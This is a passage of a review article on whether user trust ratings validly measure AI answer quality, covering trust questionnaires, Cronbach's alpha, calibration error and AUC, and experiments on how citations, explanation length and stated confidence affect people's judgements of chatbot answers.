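# User trust ratings as a measure of AI answer quality, and how fluency and citations affect them

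## What a trust rating is and what would make it valid

A trust rating is the number a person gives when asked how much they trust an AI system or one of its answers. Researchers like these ratings because collecting them is easier and faster than checking facts. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI measure it with questionnaires. Whether a high rating is a sign that the answers are good, and in particular that they are true, depends on what the person was rating and how they arrived at the number.

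*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical experiment, run in March 2024. The researchers recruited 303 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants, and asked each of them to enter ten questions of their choice. ChatGPT-4 answered each question, and the researchers' software cut any longer answer to three sentences. The site showed each answer with no citation, one citation or five, and participants rated their trust in it on a slider from 1 (least trusting) to 10 (most trusting). Average ratings were 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The paper does not report grading the answers for correctness, so we cannot tell whether ratings of about 8 were too high.

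### Trust, perceived trustworthiness, reliance and factual reliability

The most common definition of trust in research on AI comes from *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of how people depend on autopilots and other automatic systems. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug dose is vulnerable, but a participant paid two dollars to ask a question in an experiment probably loses nothing if the answer is false. Taken literally, the definition makes it doubtful that the participant's rating measures trust rather than something weaker, such as a favourable impression.

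Perceived trustworthiness is a person's estimate of how far a system deserves trust. In *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025) distinguish this estimate from trust, which they define, following research on organisations, as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. This definition makes trust closer to an intention than an attitude. *Trust Us*, a paper that compares trust as an attitude with trust as an intention, supposes that people form the intention by weighing the attitude against the risk they perceive. When people estimate trustworthiness, they judge the intentions and principles behind a system as well as its competence. A user might give a chatbot a low rating because they dislike how its maker handles data, even if they have no view on the accuracy of its answers. Ding and colleagues report the same slider score sometimes as trust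 and sometimes as perceived trustworthiness, which is a problem only when someone draws a conclusion that holds for one but not the other.

Reliance is what a person does with an answer, such as adopting it or acting on it. In Lee and See's account, beliefs shape the attitude of trust, which shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a machine but lack the time to switch it on. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023), a review of the field, also describes "reliance without trust", where people depend on a system they trust little or not at all. For example, a student with an hour left before a deadline might copy out an answer they half believe. Scharowski and colleagues therefore hold that a study which records only behaviour has not measured trust.

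Factual reliability is how often a system's answers are correct when someone checks them against an independent standard. It depends on which questions are asked, but not on users' opinions. Schlicker and colleagues imagine an AI system that classifies melanomas with 95% accuracy on light skin and 80% on dark skin, so its reliability can differ between two patients who have identical standards. They also distinguish a system's accuracy from whether that accuracy is high enough. A novice may gain a great deal from a diagnostic system that is right 85% of the time, while an expert may want 95% before paying attention to it. Two people who know the same accuracy figure can therefore give different trust ratings without either being mistaken about the facts.

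### From an answer to a number

Users who don't already know the answer to a question have to infer the quality of a response from cues, which are visible features such as its length or its links. Schlicker and colleagues define cues more broadly, to include things like a company's logo or a colleague's recommendation. In their model, adapted from psychological research on how people judge one another's personalities, an accurate judgement requires that relevant cues are available and that the person notices them and gives them the right weight. To give a trust rating, the user must also turn that judgement into a number. Errors can occur at any of these steps.

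Some cues have little to do with quality. Users tend to trust humanlike systems more, but a designer can make any system seem humanlike, whatever its abilities. Other cues would be informative, but users can't see them, such as the quality of a model's training data. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, illustrate the problem with an invented answer: "According to the agency's official notice, applications close Friday." The phrase suggests that evidence exists but gives the user nothing to open. In 368,644 real exchanges with chatbots, Biswas and Lin found that 31.9% of responses used broad language of this kind, invoking research, reports or experts, while 1.33% included a written-out web address. The archives they used did not preserve every source that users originally saw, so the true gap may be smaller, though it would have to be much smaller to change the conclusion.

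A relevant and available cue has no effect if the user overlooks it because they are in a hurry or because the interface hides it behind a faint link. Users then weigh the cues they notice. Schlicker and colleagues cite experiments in which a handful of personal experiences with a system swayed lay people more than results from large-scale testing did. Errors early in an interaction also seem to count for more than the same errors later.

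However, a user may notice all the available cues, weigh them sensibly and still give a wrong rating because nothing visible revealed the error. Schlicker and colleagues would call such a judgement justified but inaccurate. Training users to read cues better will not help when the informative cue is missing.

The last step, choosing a number, also affects the rating. Two people with the same opinion of an answer may pick 7 and 9 because one of them gives high marks less readily. Nobody told participants to treat the slider as a probability scale, so an 8 does not mean an 80% chance that the answer is correct. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, the slider started at 5 and participants had to move it before they could continue, so deliberately choosing 5 presumably took more effort than choosing any other number.

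### What validity means

Trust is an abstract concept that no instrument measures directly. In *Position*, a paper on evaluating generative AI, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) recommend the procedure that social scientists use for concepts such as ideology or democracy. Researchers narrow a loose idea to an explicit definition, build an instrument to fit it, apply the instrument, and then question the results. This separates disputes about the concept from disputes about the instrument. In the slider experiment, the instrument does not quite fit the definition. Ding and colleagues draw on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that to trust someone is to stop monitoring them. The natural instrument for that definition would be a count of how often people check. The researchers did record when a participant's mouse hovered over a citation, but their analysis uses the slider rating as the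 trust score.

*The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a handbook from the American professional bodies AERA, APA and NCME, defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of a score for a particular use. It rejects the idea that a test is valid in itself. We can therefore judge whether trust ratings are valid only after specifying what they are supposed to measure and which decision depends on them.

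Consistency is the easiest part to examine. If a trust rating is consistent, the same person would give the same answer the same number a week later, and scores on several questions about trust would rise and fall together. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) compares consistency to precision in statistics, and validity to freedom from bias. A single slider can't be used to compare one question with another, and Ding and colleagues list their one-item measure among their study's limitations. Longer questionnaires allow this comparison, but researchers still dispute whether the best-known one measures one thing or two.

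A little algebra, offered here as an illustration, shows why consistency is not enough. Suppose that a rating is

R = aQ + bC + e

where Q is the accuracy of the answer, C is a cue such as the presence of links, and e is whatever varies at random from one rater to the next. If we average the ratings of n people, the variance of e falls to 1/n of what it was, while bC stays exactly the same. A thousand people who each add half a point for a link will produce a very steady average that is half a point too high.

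*Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a paper on the evaluation of AI agents, describes criterion validity as whether a score correlates with an external criterion of the thing one wants to measure. For accuracy, the criterion would be a verdict on each answer from someone who has checked it. The verdicts need scrutiny too, because if graders skim the same links and form the same impression as users, the two sets of scores will agree whether or not the answers are accurate.

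Even a real correlation between trust ratings and accuracy can be fragile. Suppose that a in the formula is zero, meaning raters do not respond to accuracy, but that answers with links are correct more often. Ratings will then correlate with accuracy only because raters respond to links, and the correlation will disappear once a developer attaches links to every answer. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) proposes changing the underlying quality that a cue is supposed to reflect and seeing whether people's trust changes with it. Another test is to change the cue but not the answer, as Ding and colleagues did when they gave some participants links taken at random from other people's questions.

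That second manipulation bears on discriminant validity, which means that a score is not affected by things that should not matter. (Discrimination is a different idea, the degree to which correct answers get higher ratings than incorrect ones.) AERA, APA and NCME use the example of handwriting, which should not affect a judge's view of what an essay says. With AI answers, the difficulty is deciding which features should not matter. A rating should respond to a link to a page that supports the claim, because that link is evidence of accuracy, but not to a link to an unrelated page. Length is irrelevant to whether a date is right, but it may matter a good deal to someone who wanted an explanation. Researchers have to decide which features should matter before the experiment, because otherwise they can interpret almost any effect of presentation as either bias or good judgment.

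### One number, three uses

Judging a single answer is the use of trust ratings closest to the user's own situation. For this use, ratings must be higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones, and testing that requires answers already known to be correct or incorrect. Ratings that reflect only general confidence in the system don't meet this requirement. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time and a user gives every answer the same high rating, the ratings may match its overall accuracy well, but they can't help identify the 5% of answers that are wrong.

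Comparing systems is in one way less demanding, because averaging over many answers reduces random errors, and errors that the systems share cancel out. Other errors remain. If one chatbot displays links and its rival does not, the difference between their average ratings includes the term bC. The mix of questions can also bias the comparison. Ding and colleagues found that answers to factual questions scored about 0.37 points higher than answers to other questions, roughly the size of the gap between answers with one citation and answers with none. Two equally accurate chatbots could therefore have different averages because their users ask about different things. Using ratings to compare systems requires evidence that systems with higher ratings also do better when someone audits their answers, on the same questions.

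*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, describes validation as a chain of inferences from a performance to a score, from the score to similar tasks, from those tasks to the real domain, and from there to a decision. A company that wants to use trust ratings to predict whether people will adopt its product needs the later inferences to hold. It would check the ratings against what people do afterwards, so the accuracy of the answers may not matter. Sensitivity to polish or a famous brand would be a defect in a measure of accuracy, but it could improve the forecast if polish and brand also persuade people to use the product. The same rating could then be valid for predicting adoption but not for judging whether answers are true.

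Even so, whether trust ratings predict adoption needs separate evidence. Ding and colleagues note, citing earlier experiments, that a rise in trust does not necessarily lead to more adoption or reliance. Schlicker and colleagues note that people who trust a system may still do the task themselves when a mistake would have serious consequences. Behaviour is also an imperfect criterion for validating trust ratings. In Biswas and Lin's records, users questioned or disputed 28.7% of the responses they could have checked, and carried on without visible objection after the rest. Some who carried on may have verified the answer elsewhere, and others may not have believed it.

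A single question about trust also cannot separate the different parts of answer quality. These include relevance, clarity and usefulness as well as accuracy, and users are often well placed to judge the first three. The demonstration in Ding and colleagues' experiment used the question "How far is it from the earth to the moon?" Anyone can tell whether the reply gives a distance to the moon and is easy to follow, but a person who needed to ask does not know whether the number of kilometres is right. A high mark on the slider could reflect any of these qualities.

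## What trust questionnaires capture

When people rate their trust on a single slider, researchers can't tell which part of an answer's quality they are rating. Questionnaires that ask people to rate several statements, or items, one at a time could in principle separate these parts. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found 30 different scales for trust in technology, along with many single questions. The items range from the system's motives to the user's feelings, and few are about whether answers are true.

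### The main instruments

The most widely used trust scale, which Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published in 2000, has 12 statements about "the system" that people rate from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". Most of the other seven express trust, such as "The system is dependable" and "I can trust the system". "The system is reliable" comes closest to factual accuracy, but no item mentions correct answers.

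Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) built the scale from people's judgements of words. For *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, they asked 120 people at a university how closely each of 96 words, such as "loyalty" and "deception", was related to trust or to distrust. Another 30 people compared 30 of the words in pairs. The researchers then grouped words with similar meanings and wrote 12 statements from the groups. None of these participants rated a machine. Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database (2025), a catalogue of questionnaires for research on people and robots, gave the scale 46% on their checklist. They noted that the original paper did not define trust or test validity, and that it was unclear whether anyone had tried out the finished statements.

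Later scales for automation cover a wider range of topics. The HRI Scale Database also lists a 19-item questionnaire by Moritz Körber, whose items include "The system works reliably", "The developers are trustworthy" and "I already know similar systems". If a researcher averaged all 19 items, a chatbot's score could rise because the user had tried a rival product.

Scales of message credibility are about a text rather than the system that produced it, so they come closer to measuring the quality of an answer. For example, after reading each set of health information, participants in *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) rated 13 statements, including "The information appears to be objective." But a reader can judge whether a text appears objective without knowing whether it is right. At the other extreme, some scales are about AI in general. A questionnaire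 by Katase, used in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), includes the item "AI generally produces correct results". This item is about correctness, but researchers can't use a person's response to it to tell a good chatbot from a bad one.

Researchers have recently made trust scales specifically for chatbots. For *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models*, De Duro, Veltri and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,000 Americans and built their scale from the responses of the 521 who had used a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They divided trust into "closeness" and "reliance". One closeness item is about feeling "a sense of dismay" if conversations with a language model suddenly stopped, and one reliance item is about being able to count on these models not to make one's job harder through "careless work".

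The only item about hallucinations, or invented facts, was that language models work "mostly with competence and precision, without hallucinations". De Duro and colleagues dropped it because responses to it were related about equally to closeness and reliance. They argue that the remaining items carry the same information. That may be true of differences between people at one moment, but it needn't hold over time. A user who learns that a chatbot invents references might change their response to the dropped item but still dread losing the chatbot.

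*Construction and validation of the Emotional Trust in Artificial Intelligence Scale (CEIA)* presents a scale with four dimensions: perceived authenticity, emotional validation, affective recognition and symbolic bond. Someone could score highly on all four with a chatbot that is usually wrong.

The scale best suited to measuring trust in a single answer was made for health advice. In *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 to draft 60 items, then cut them to ten through automated selection followed by review by ten experts. Five items express trust, such as "I feel comfortable about following the AI's health advice", and five express distrust, such as "I think following the AI's advice could pose health risks." People answer about one specific piece of advice, so a researcher could compare their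 scores with whether that advice was correct.

Many experiments still use single questions, and "trust" can then be a loose label. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) defines "relative trust" as how comfortable people would feel using a language model for a task, minus how comfortable they would feel using a search engine. People might feel more comfortable with a chatbot just because its answers are quicker to read. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) measured trust, perceived accuracy, the sufficiency of the information and sentiment separately in an experiment with 5,151 people. This is a better way to use short questions, because researchers can see whether trust changes when perceived accuracy does not.

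### Trust and distrust as separate factors

Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of a single scale because words' ratings for the two correlated at about −0.95. But this correlation is across words, not across people judging a machine. Even if everyone associates "honesty" with trust rather than distrust, a user may still find a chatbot dependable for some tasks and misleading for others.

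Scharowski and colleagues tested the scale in a preregistered experiment, meaning they filed their hypotheses and plans before collecting data. Each of 1,485 Americans watched two videos, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. One system performed well and the other failed. The good chatbot gave true answers to basic questions, such as that a mouse is smaller than an elephant. The bad one answered that 50 is bigger than 5000 and that the sky is brown. After each video, participants completed the 12 items, with "the AI" in place of "the system".

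The researchers then used confirmatory factor analysis, which tests how well a proposed set of underlying factors accounts for the correlations between items. They compared a model with a single trust factor to one with separate factors for trust and distrust. In the table, RMSEA and SRMR measure how far a model is from the data, so lower is better. CFI measures how much better the model fits than one in which the items are unrelated, so higher is better.

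| Fit statistic | Desired value | One factor | Two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSEA | below .06 | .157 | .103 |
| SRMR | .08 or lower | .085 | .051 |
| CFI | .95 or higher | .887 | .952 |

The single-factor model missed all three fit targets. The two-factor model fit much better but still missed the RMSEA target by a wide margin, so the evidence against one factor is stronger than the evidence for exactly two. Across people, trust and distrust correlated at −.70, which is strong but well short of −.95.

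Scores differed greatly between good and bad systems. The accurate chatbot averaged 4.57 for trust and 2.31 for distrust, and the inaccurate one averaged 2.00 and 4.81. For the car, trust fell from 4.10 to 2.06 and distrust rose from 2.90 to 4.95.

The two factors may instead reflect how the items are worded, as Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge. All the trust items are favourable and all the distrust items are unfavourable, and people may misread unfavourable statements or respond to them differently. The researchers point out that trust and distrust also related differently to emotion. Trust correlated at .41 with positive feelings and −.32 with negative feelings, while distrust correlated at −.17 with positive feelings and .46 with negative feelings. However, a habit of giving high marks to everything would also produce this pattern, because it would strengthen the two positive correlations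 and weaken the two negative ones. A better test would be to add unfavourably worded trust items, such as "The AI is not dependable", and see whether they group with the other trust items or with the distrust items.

Scharowski and colleagues advise researchers to average the first five items into a distrust score and the other seven into a trust score, and never to combine them. An invented example shows why. Suppose that one person gives 6 to every item because they find a chatbot excellent for poems and dangerous for references. A newcomer with no strong views gives 3 to all seven trust items, 2 to four distrust items and 1 to the fifth. To get a single score, a researcher reverses the distrust items by subtracting each from 8 and then averages all 12:

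First person: (7 × 6 + 5 × 2) / 12 = 4.33

Newcomer: (7 × 3 + 4 × 6 + 7) / 12 = 4.33

Both people get the same combined score, though the first has a clear idea of when to check the chatbot's work and the newcomer has none. With a correlation of −.70, people as divided as the first are probably uncommon, so combining the items will often do little harm. Combining them matters more when a feature changes only one of the two scores. For example, Kopka and colleagues suggest that references might reduce distrust without increasing trust, which a combined score would show as a general rise in trust.

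This advice is not yet standard practice. McGrath and colleagues also found two factors in their data but averaged all 12 items into one trust score.

### Consistency and Cronbach's alpha

Researchers usually defend a questionnaire by reporting its Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely the responses to its items agree. For a scale with k items,

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

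The variances are across people. If the items are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is 0. If people who rate one item high also rate the others high, the total varies much more than that, and alpha approaches 1. Scharowski and colleagues found an alpha of .94 for the trust items and .88 for the distrust items, and they count anything above .80 as good.

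Cronbach's alpha measures how closely the items in a questionnaire agree, not whether they measure the right thing. For example, four people might each see one answer and rate three statements, such as "I can trust the AI", from 1 to 7. If they can't tell whether the answer is correct and go by the links instead, alpha can still be high.

| Person | Answer seen | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Total |
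|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Wrong, with links | 7 | 6 | 7 | 20 |
| B | Wrong, with links | 6 | 7 | 6 | 19 |
| C | Right, no links | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| D | Right, no links | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 |

Each of the three items has a variance of 5.67, so the item variances add up to 17. The total score has a variance of 48.33. Cronbach's alpha is 3/2 × (1 − 17/48.33), or 0.97, which most researchers would call excellent. Yet the average trust rating is 6.5 for the wrong answers and 2.5 for the right ones.

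Alpha also rises when researchers add items or make them more alike, for example by asking the same thing in slightly different words. If every pair of items has the same correlation r, and all items have the same variance, alpha for k items is kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). With r = .5, three items give an alpha of .75 and 12 items give .92. In Kopka and colleagues' health scale, the average correlation between the five trust items is .75, which gives .94, the figure they report. They say that such high correlations suggest a narrow scale.

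A high alpha does not show that a scale measures only one thing. McGrath and colleagues' 12 items had an alpha of .94 despite having two factors. Kopka and colleagues recommend scoring trust and distrust separately, although their ten items together had an alpha of .95.

### What changes a score when the answer stays the same

Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications in this field modify the questionnaires they use, often by replacing "the system" with the name of their own technology. They also cite evidence that the term used for a technology affects how people judge it. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* goes further and adapts a scale for trust in online legal advice to AI health information. The adapted version may work well, but the original validation does not establish that, and *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) warns that altering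 parts of a validated survey can easily undermine it.

Even a carefully written trust item can produce unexpected responses. De Duro and colleagues included "Despite trusting LLMs' results overall, the last word is always mine", which they expected people with less trust to endorse. Instead, people who scored higher on the other trust items also tended to agree more with this one. The researchers suspect that people responded to the opening clause and paid little attention to the rest. Heavy users may also both trust chatbots and insist on the last word, in which case the item measures something sensible, but it is unclear whether agreement indicates more trust or less.

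Agreement bias is the tendency to agree with statements whatever they are about. If it leads someone to add a point to every rating, their average score rises by a full point on a scale with only favourable items. On Jian, Bisantz and Drury's scale, seven items go up and five reversed items go down, so the combined average rises by only 2/12, or about 0.17. Scoring trust and distrust separately removes this protection, because both scores rise by a point. It also makes it hard to tell whether a person who gave 6 to every item has mixed feelings or is just clicking 6. This is a real drawback of Scharowski and colleagues' advice, although attention checks can identify some of the people who are just clicking.

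Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) found in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* that the older scale is skewed toward positive ratings despite its mixture of items. An average above the midpoint is therefore weak evidence that people trust a system. They also counted at least 100 reports that had used the scale unaltered.

A slider's starting position might also affect ratings. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, the handle started at 5, so participants who moved it only a little would have given ratings near the middle of the scale. If this shifts ratings by the same amount in every group, it doesn't affect comparisons between answers with and without citations, but it does change the average of about 8, the number someone would quote as evidence that users trust chatbots. Researchers could measure the effect by starting the handle at a random position for each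 person.

Low stakes gave reason to doubt that Ding and colleagues' slider measured trust, and they are a problem for questionnaires too. Scharowski and colleagues asked participants to rate how risky each scenario was, from 0 to 100. The scenario with the accurate chatbot averaged 8, compared with 39 for the one with the car that drove safely. Participants saw almost no risk in the chatbot scenario but still gave the chatbot a trust score of 4.57. Warren and colleagues found that people were sceptical of answers to medical questions, with or without sources or statements of confidence, which suggests that ratings of trivia answers don't transfer to health answers.

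Paying participants encourages careful trust ratings only if the payment depends on those ratings. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an AI's answer was right. This gave them a reason to examine the answers, but their pay did not depend on how carefully they later rated the statement "I trust the AI system's outputs."

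### Have researchers tested the scales against accuracy?

Scharowski and colleagues came closest to testing whether trust ratings track answer quality, since one of their chatbots was right and the other wrong. But the wrong one claimed that 50 is bigger than 5000, an error anyone would notice. Their result shows that people lower their ratings when they notice errors, which is a minimum requirement for a trust scale. People who ask a chatbot about something they don't know may not notice its errors, so the scale could pass this test and still fail completely for them.

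McGrath and colleagues had participants read descriptions of AI systems rather than answers from them. The system described either performed well or badly, or acted with more or less integrity, for example by being fair or unfair to the user. The researchers also made a three-item version of the scale, which covers whether people feel confident in an assistant, find it reliable and can trust it. Better performance raised its average from 2.66 to 5.22, and greater integrity raised it from 2.92 to 5.30, which the researchers take as evidence that the short form is sensitive to both. As a result, one can't tell from a low score whether people think an assistant is incompetent or unfair, even though none of the three items mentions fairness.

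*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) used the three-item version with AI answers, some of them incorrect. Participants completed it after the task, with items such as "The AI tool was reliable". A score like this covers the right and wrong answers together, so it can't show whether a person trusted the right ones more. Participants in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* also rated the system as a whole, but the researchers fixed its accuracy at four correct answers out of eight and varied the explanations. Any difference in trust between the groups that saw different explanations must therefore come from something other than accuracy.

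Other validations use different criteria. De Duro and colleagues compared their scale with personality, cognitive flexibility and emotional distress, while Kopka and colleagues compared theirs with reliance on AI advice. In the Kopka study, 385 British participants read a description of symptoms, chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care, saw the AI's advice, and chose again. Among the 146 whose first choice differed from the advice, switching to it had a correlation of .35 with the new scale's trust score (95% confidence interval .20 to .49) and .24 with the score on Jian, Bisantz and Drury's older scale (.09 to .39). The intervals overlap, so the newer scale's advantage is uncertain.

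These correlations are much weaker than those with stated intentions. In McGrath and colleagues' studies, models that included trust scores explained at least 70% of the variation in whether people said they would follow a system's recommendations. A correlation of .24 corresponds to about 6% of the variation. Part of the gap probably arises because people reported their trust and intentions in the same sitting, about a system they had only imagined.

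People can follow bad advice, and Kopka and colleagues do not report whether trust was higher when the advice was right. They propose that future studies have people complete the scale after several pieces of advice, to see whether scores change with the system's accuracy. The equivalent test for a single answer would randomly assign people correct or incorrect answers to questions they can't answer themselves, and compare the two groups' trust scores.

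## How well ratings separate correct from incorrect answers

Some experiments come close to this test. Researchers determine which of a model's answers are correct, then show the answers to people and ask how likely each one is to be right. Non-experts' ratings have usually been only slightly better than chance at identifying wrong answers. People are often overconfident too, but that is a separate problem that depends heavily on how many of the answers are correct.

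### Calibration error and AUC

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far people's confidence is from the actual accuracy. A researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, compares the average confidence in each bin with the proportion of its answers that are correct, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |confidence_b − accuracy_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. A score of 0 means that confidence matches accuracy in every bin.

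The area under the curve (AUC) measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half:

AUC = (pairs with the correct answer rated higher + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

Each pair consists of one correct and one incorrect answer. Perfect discrimination gives an AUC of 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

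In this invented example, three people rate the same ten answers, five of which are correct.

| Answer | Correct? | Ann | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 90% | 50% | 95% |
| 2 | Yes | 90% | 50% | 95% |
| 3 | Yes | 90% | 50% | 95% |
| 4 | Yes | 70% | 50% | 95% |
| 5 | Yes | 50% | 50% | 95% |
| 6 | No | 90% | 50% | 85% |
| 7 | No | 90% | 50% | 85% |
| 8 | No | 70% | 50% | 85% |
| 9 | No | 70% | 50% | 85% |
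| 10 | No | 50% | 50% | 85% |

Ann gave 90% to five answers, and three of them were correct. She gave 70% to three answers, one of them correct, and 50% to two answers, one of them correct. Her calibration error is

5/10 × |0.90 − 0.60| + 3/10 × |0.70 − 0.33| + 2/10 × |0.50 − 0.50| = 0.26

There are 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. Ann rated the correct one higher in ten pairs, the same in nine and lower in six, so her AUC is (10 + 4.5) / 25 = 0.58.

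Ben has a calibration error of 0 because he rated every answer 50% and half of them were correct. But his AUC is 0.5, so his ratings don't help find the errors. Cal has a large calibration error, 0.45, but an AUC of 1. Anyone who knew Cal's rating habits could find every error by looking for ratings below 90%.

A pattern like Cal's occurs in practice. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) asked a model to estimate its chances of settling open mathematical conjectures. On 87 of them, the model's estimates averaged 62%, but it succeeded on 10%. The estimates were much too high to use as probabilities, but they had an AUC of 0.71, so they would still have helped a mathematician decide which attempts to read first.

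### People's confidence compared with the model's

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured calibration and discrimination for three models. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a set of high-school to professional-level exam questions. GPT-4o mini gave short answers to trivia questions. The researchers recruited 301 Americans through Prolific; 122 saw the models' default explanations, and 179 saw explanations that the researchers had altered. Each person read 40 answers with explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

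The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, which participants never saw. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model assigned to the letter it chose. For trivia, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was true or false and used the probability it assigned to "true".

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, model's internal confidence | .104 | .154 | .141 |
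| ECE, people with default explanations | .264 | .291 | .165 |
| ECE, people with matched wording | .150 | .225 | .111 |
| AUC, model's internal confidence | .751 | .746 | .781 |
| AUC, people with default explanations | .589 | .602 | .593 |
| AUC, people with matched wording | .694 | .652 | .689 |

With default explanations, people's AUC was 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal confidence. Ann's invented ratings separate correct from incorrect answers about as well as real people's ratings of GPT-3.5. Knowledge of the subject didn't seem to help much. For GPT-3.5, the AUC was 0.600 for people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic and 0.579 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

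The comparison is a little unfair to the participants, who had to judge from the text alone. Their low AUC mainly shows that the explanations conveyed little of the information in the models' probabilities. A model can estimate its accuracy well and still produce equally confident explanations for its correct and incorrect answers.

The amount of over-trust in this experiment is not a good estimate of over-trust in everyday use. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions that covered the whole range of model confidence, so they included many more hard questions than a random sample would. As a result, GPT-3.5 was right on 55% of the questions, PaLM 2 on 50% and GPT-4o mini on 63%. GPT-4o mini was right on 85% of the 5,000 trivia questions the researchers chose from.

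### Longer explanations and matched wording

The altered explanations began with a statement that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure of its answer. Each level of confidence came in three lengths: long (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), short (24 to 34 words) and the opening statement alone, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." The researchers showed each question about equally often in all nine versions, so neither length nor stated confidence was related to whether the answer was right.

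Participants were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in bare statements. But AUC was slightly lower for long explanations (0.54) than for bare statements (0.57). Steyvers and colleagues report a Bayes factor of 0.23 for this difference, meaning that the data were about four times as likely if length had no effect on discrimination as if it had one. Long explanations therefore raised confidence without helping people find errors, but there is no good evidence that they made people worse at finding them.

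A bare statement contains no reasoning, so people who did better than chance with one must have used their own knowledge or their sense of how hard the question was. Adding about a hundred words of explanation gave them no more useful information. This may be partly because the models were told how to write their explanations. For example, GPT-3.5 correctly answered a physics question, but when told to explain briefly why it was not sure, it named a different option as correct.

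People responded strongly to the stated confidence, so one possible remedy is to have the model write "I am not sure" only when its internal confidence is low. Participants did not use a system that worked this way, although a UC Irvine (2025) press release describes the uncertainty language in the experiment as "linked to the LLM's internal confidence". Steyvers and colleagues simulated such a system afterwards by keeping only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, such as "not sure" when GPT-3.5's confidence was 65% or lower. As the table shows, people's AUC rose to between 0.65 and 0.69, and calibration error fell for all three models.

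The researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data, which overstates the method's benefit. Averaged over every cut-off they tried for GPT-3.5, AUC was 0.65 and calibration error was 0.20, still better than the 0.59 and 0.26 for default explanations. A further experiment with 81 people, in which the models rewrote their default explanations to sound either more or less sure, had similar results. The improvement is therefore probably real, though smaller than the table shows.

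Although matched wording improved discrimination, it did not make participants' own answers more accurate in the multiple-choice experiments, where they answered after seeing the model's answer. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know what to replace it with. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Outside an experiment, people could look the answer up, so knowing which answers to doubt would be more useful.

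Matched wording can only be as informative as the model's confidence. Results from 2026 on this are mixed:

- *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) found that the confidence models report generally tracks their accuracy but is too high. On a test with images, even the best-calibrated model, Claude Sonnet 5, was overconfident by 10 percentage points.
- *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated.
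- *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found little difference between the confidence models stated in their correct answers and in their incorrect ones.
- *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy. Even the best of the newest models was only about 12 points more confident when it was right than when it was wrong.

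These papers study the confidence that models state in words or numbers, while Steyvers and colleagues used the model's internal probabilities, which usually contain more information. A chatbot that only states its confidence may therefore help users less than the simulation suggests.

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. Some participants saw no uncertainty information, while others saw the model's uncertainty as a single score for the answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on individual words. None of the displays reliably improved the accuracy of people's final answers. Shading individual words made people agree with the model more often, and scoring each step made them less likely to search the web or open the links. The researchers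 deliberately did not select answers with good uncertainty estimates, so some participants will have seen a confident score beside a wrong answer. This is realistic, but it means the experiment tested the quality of the estimates as well as people's ability to use them.

### Lay ratings of medical answers

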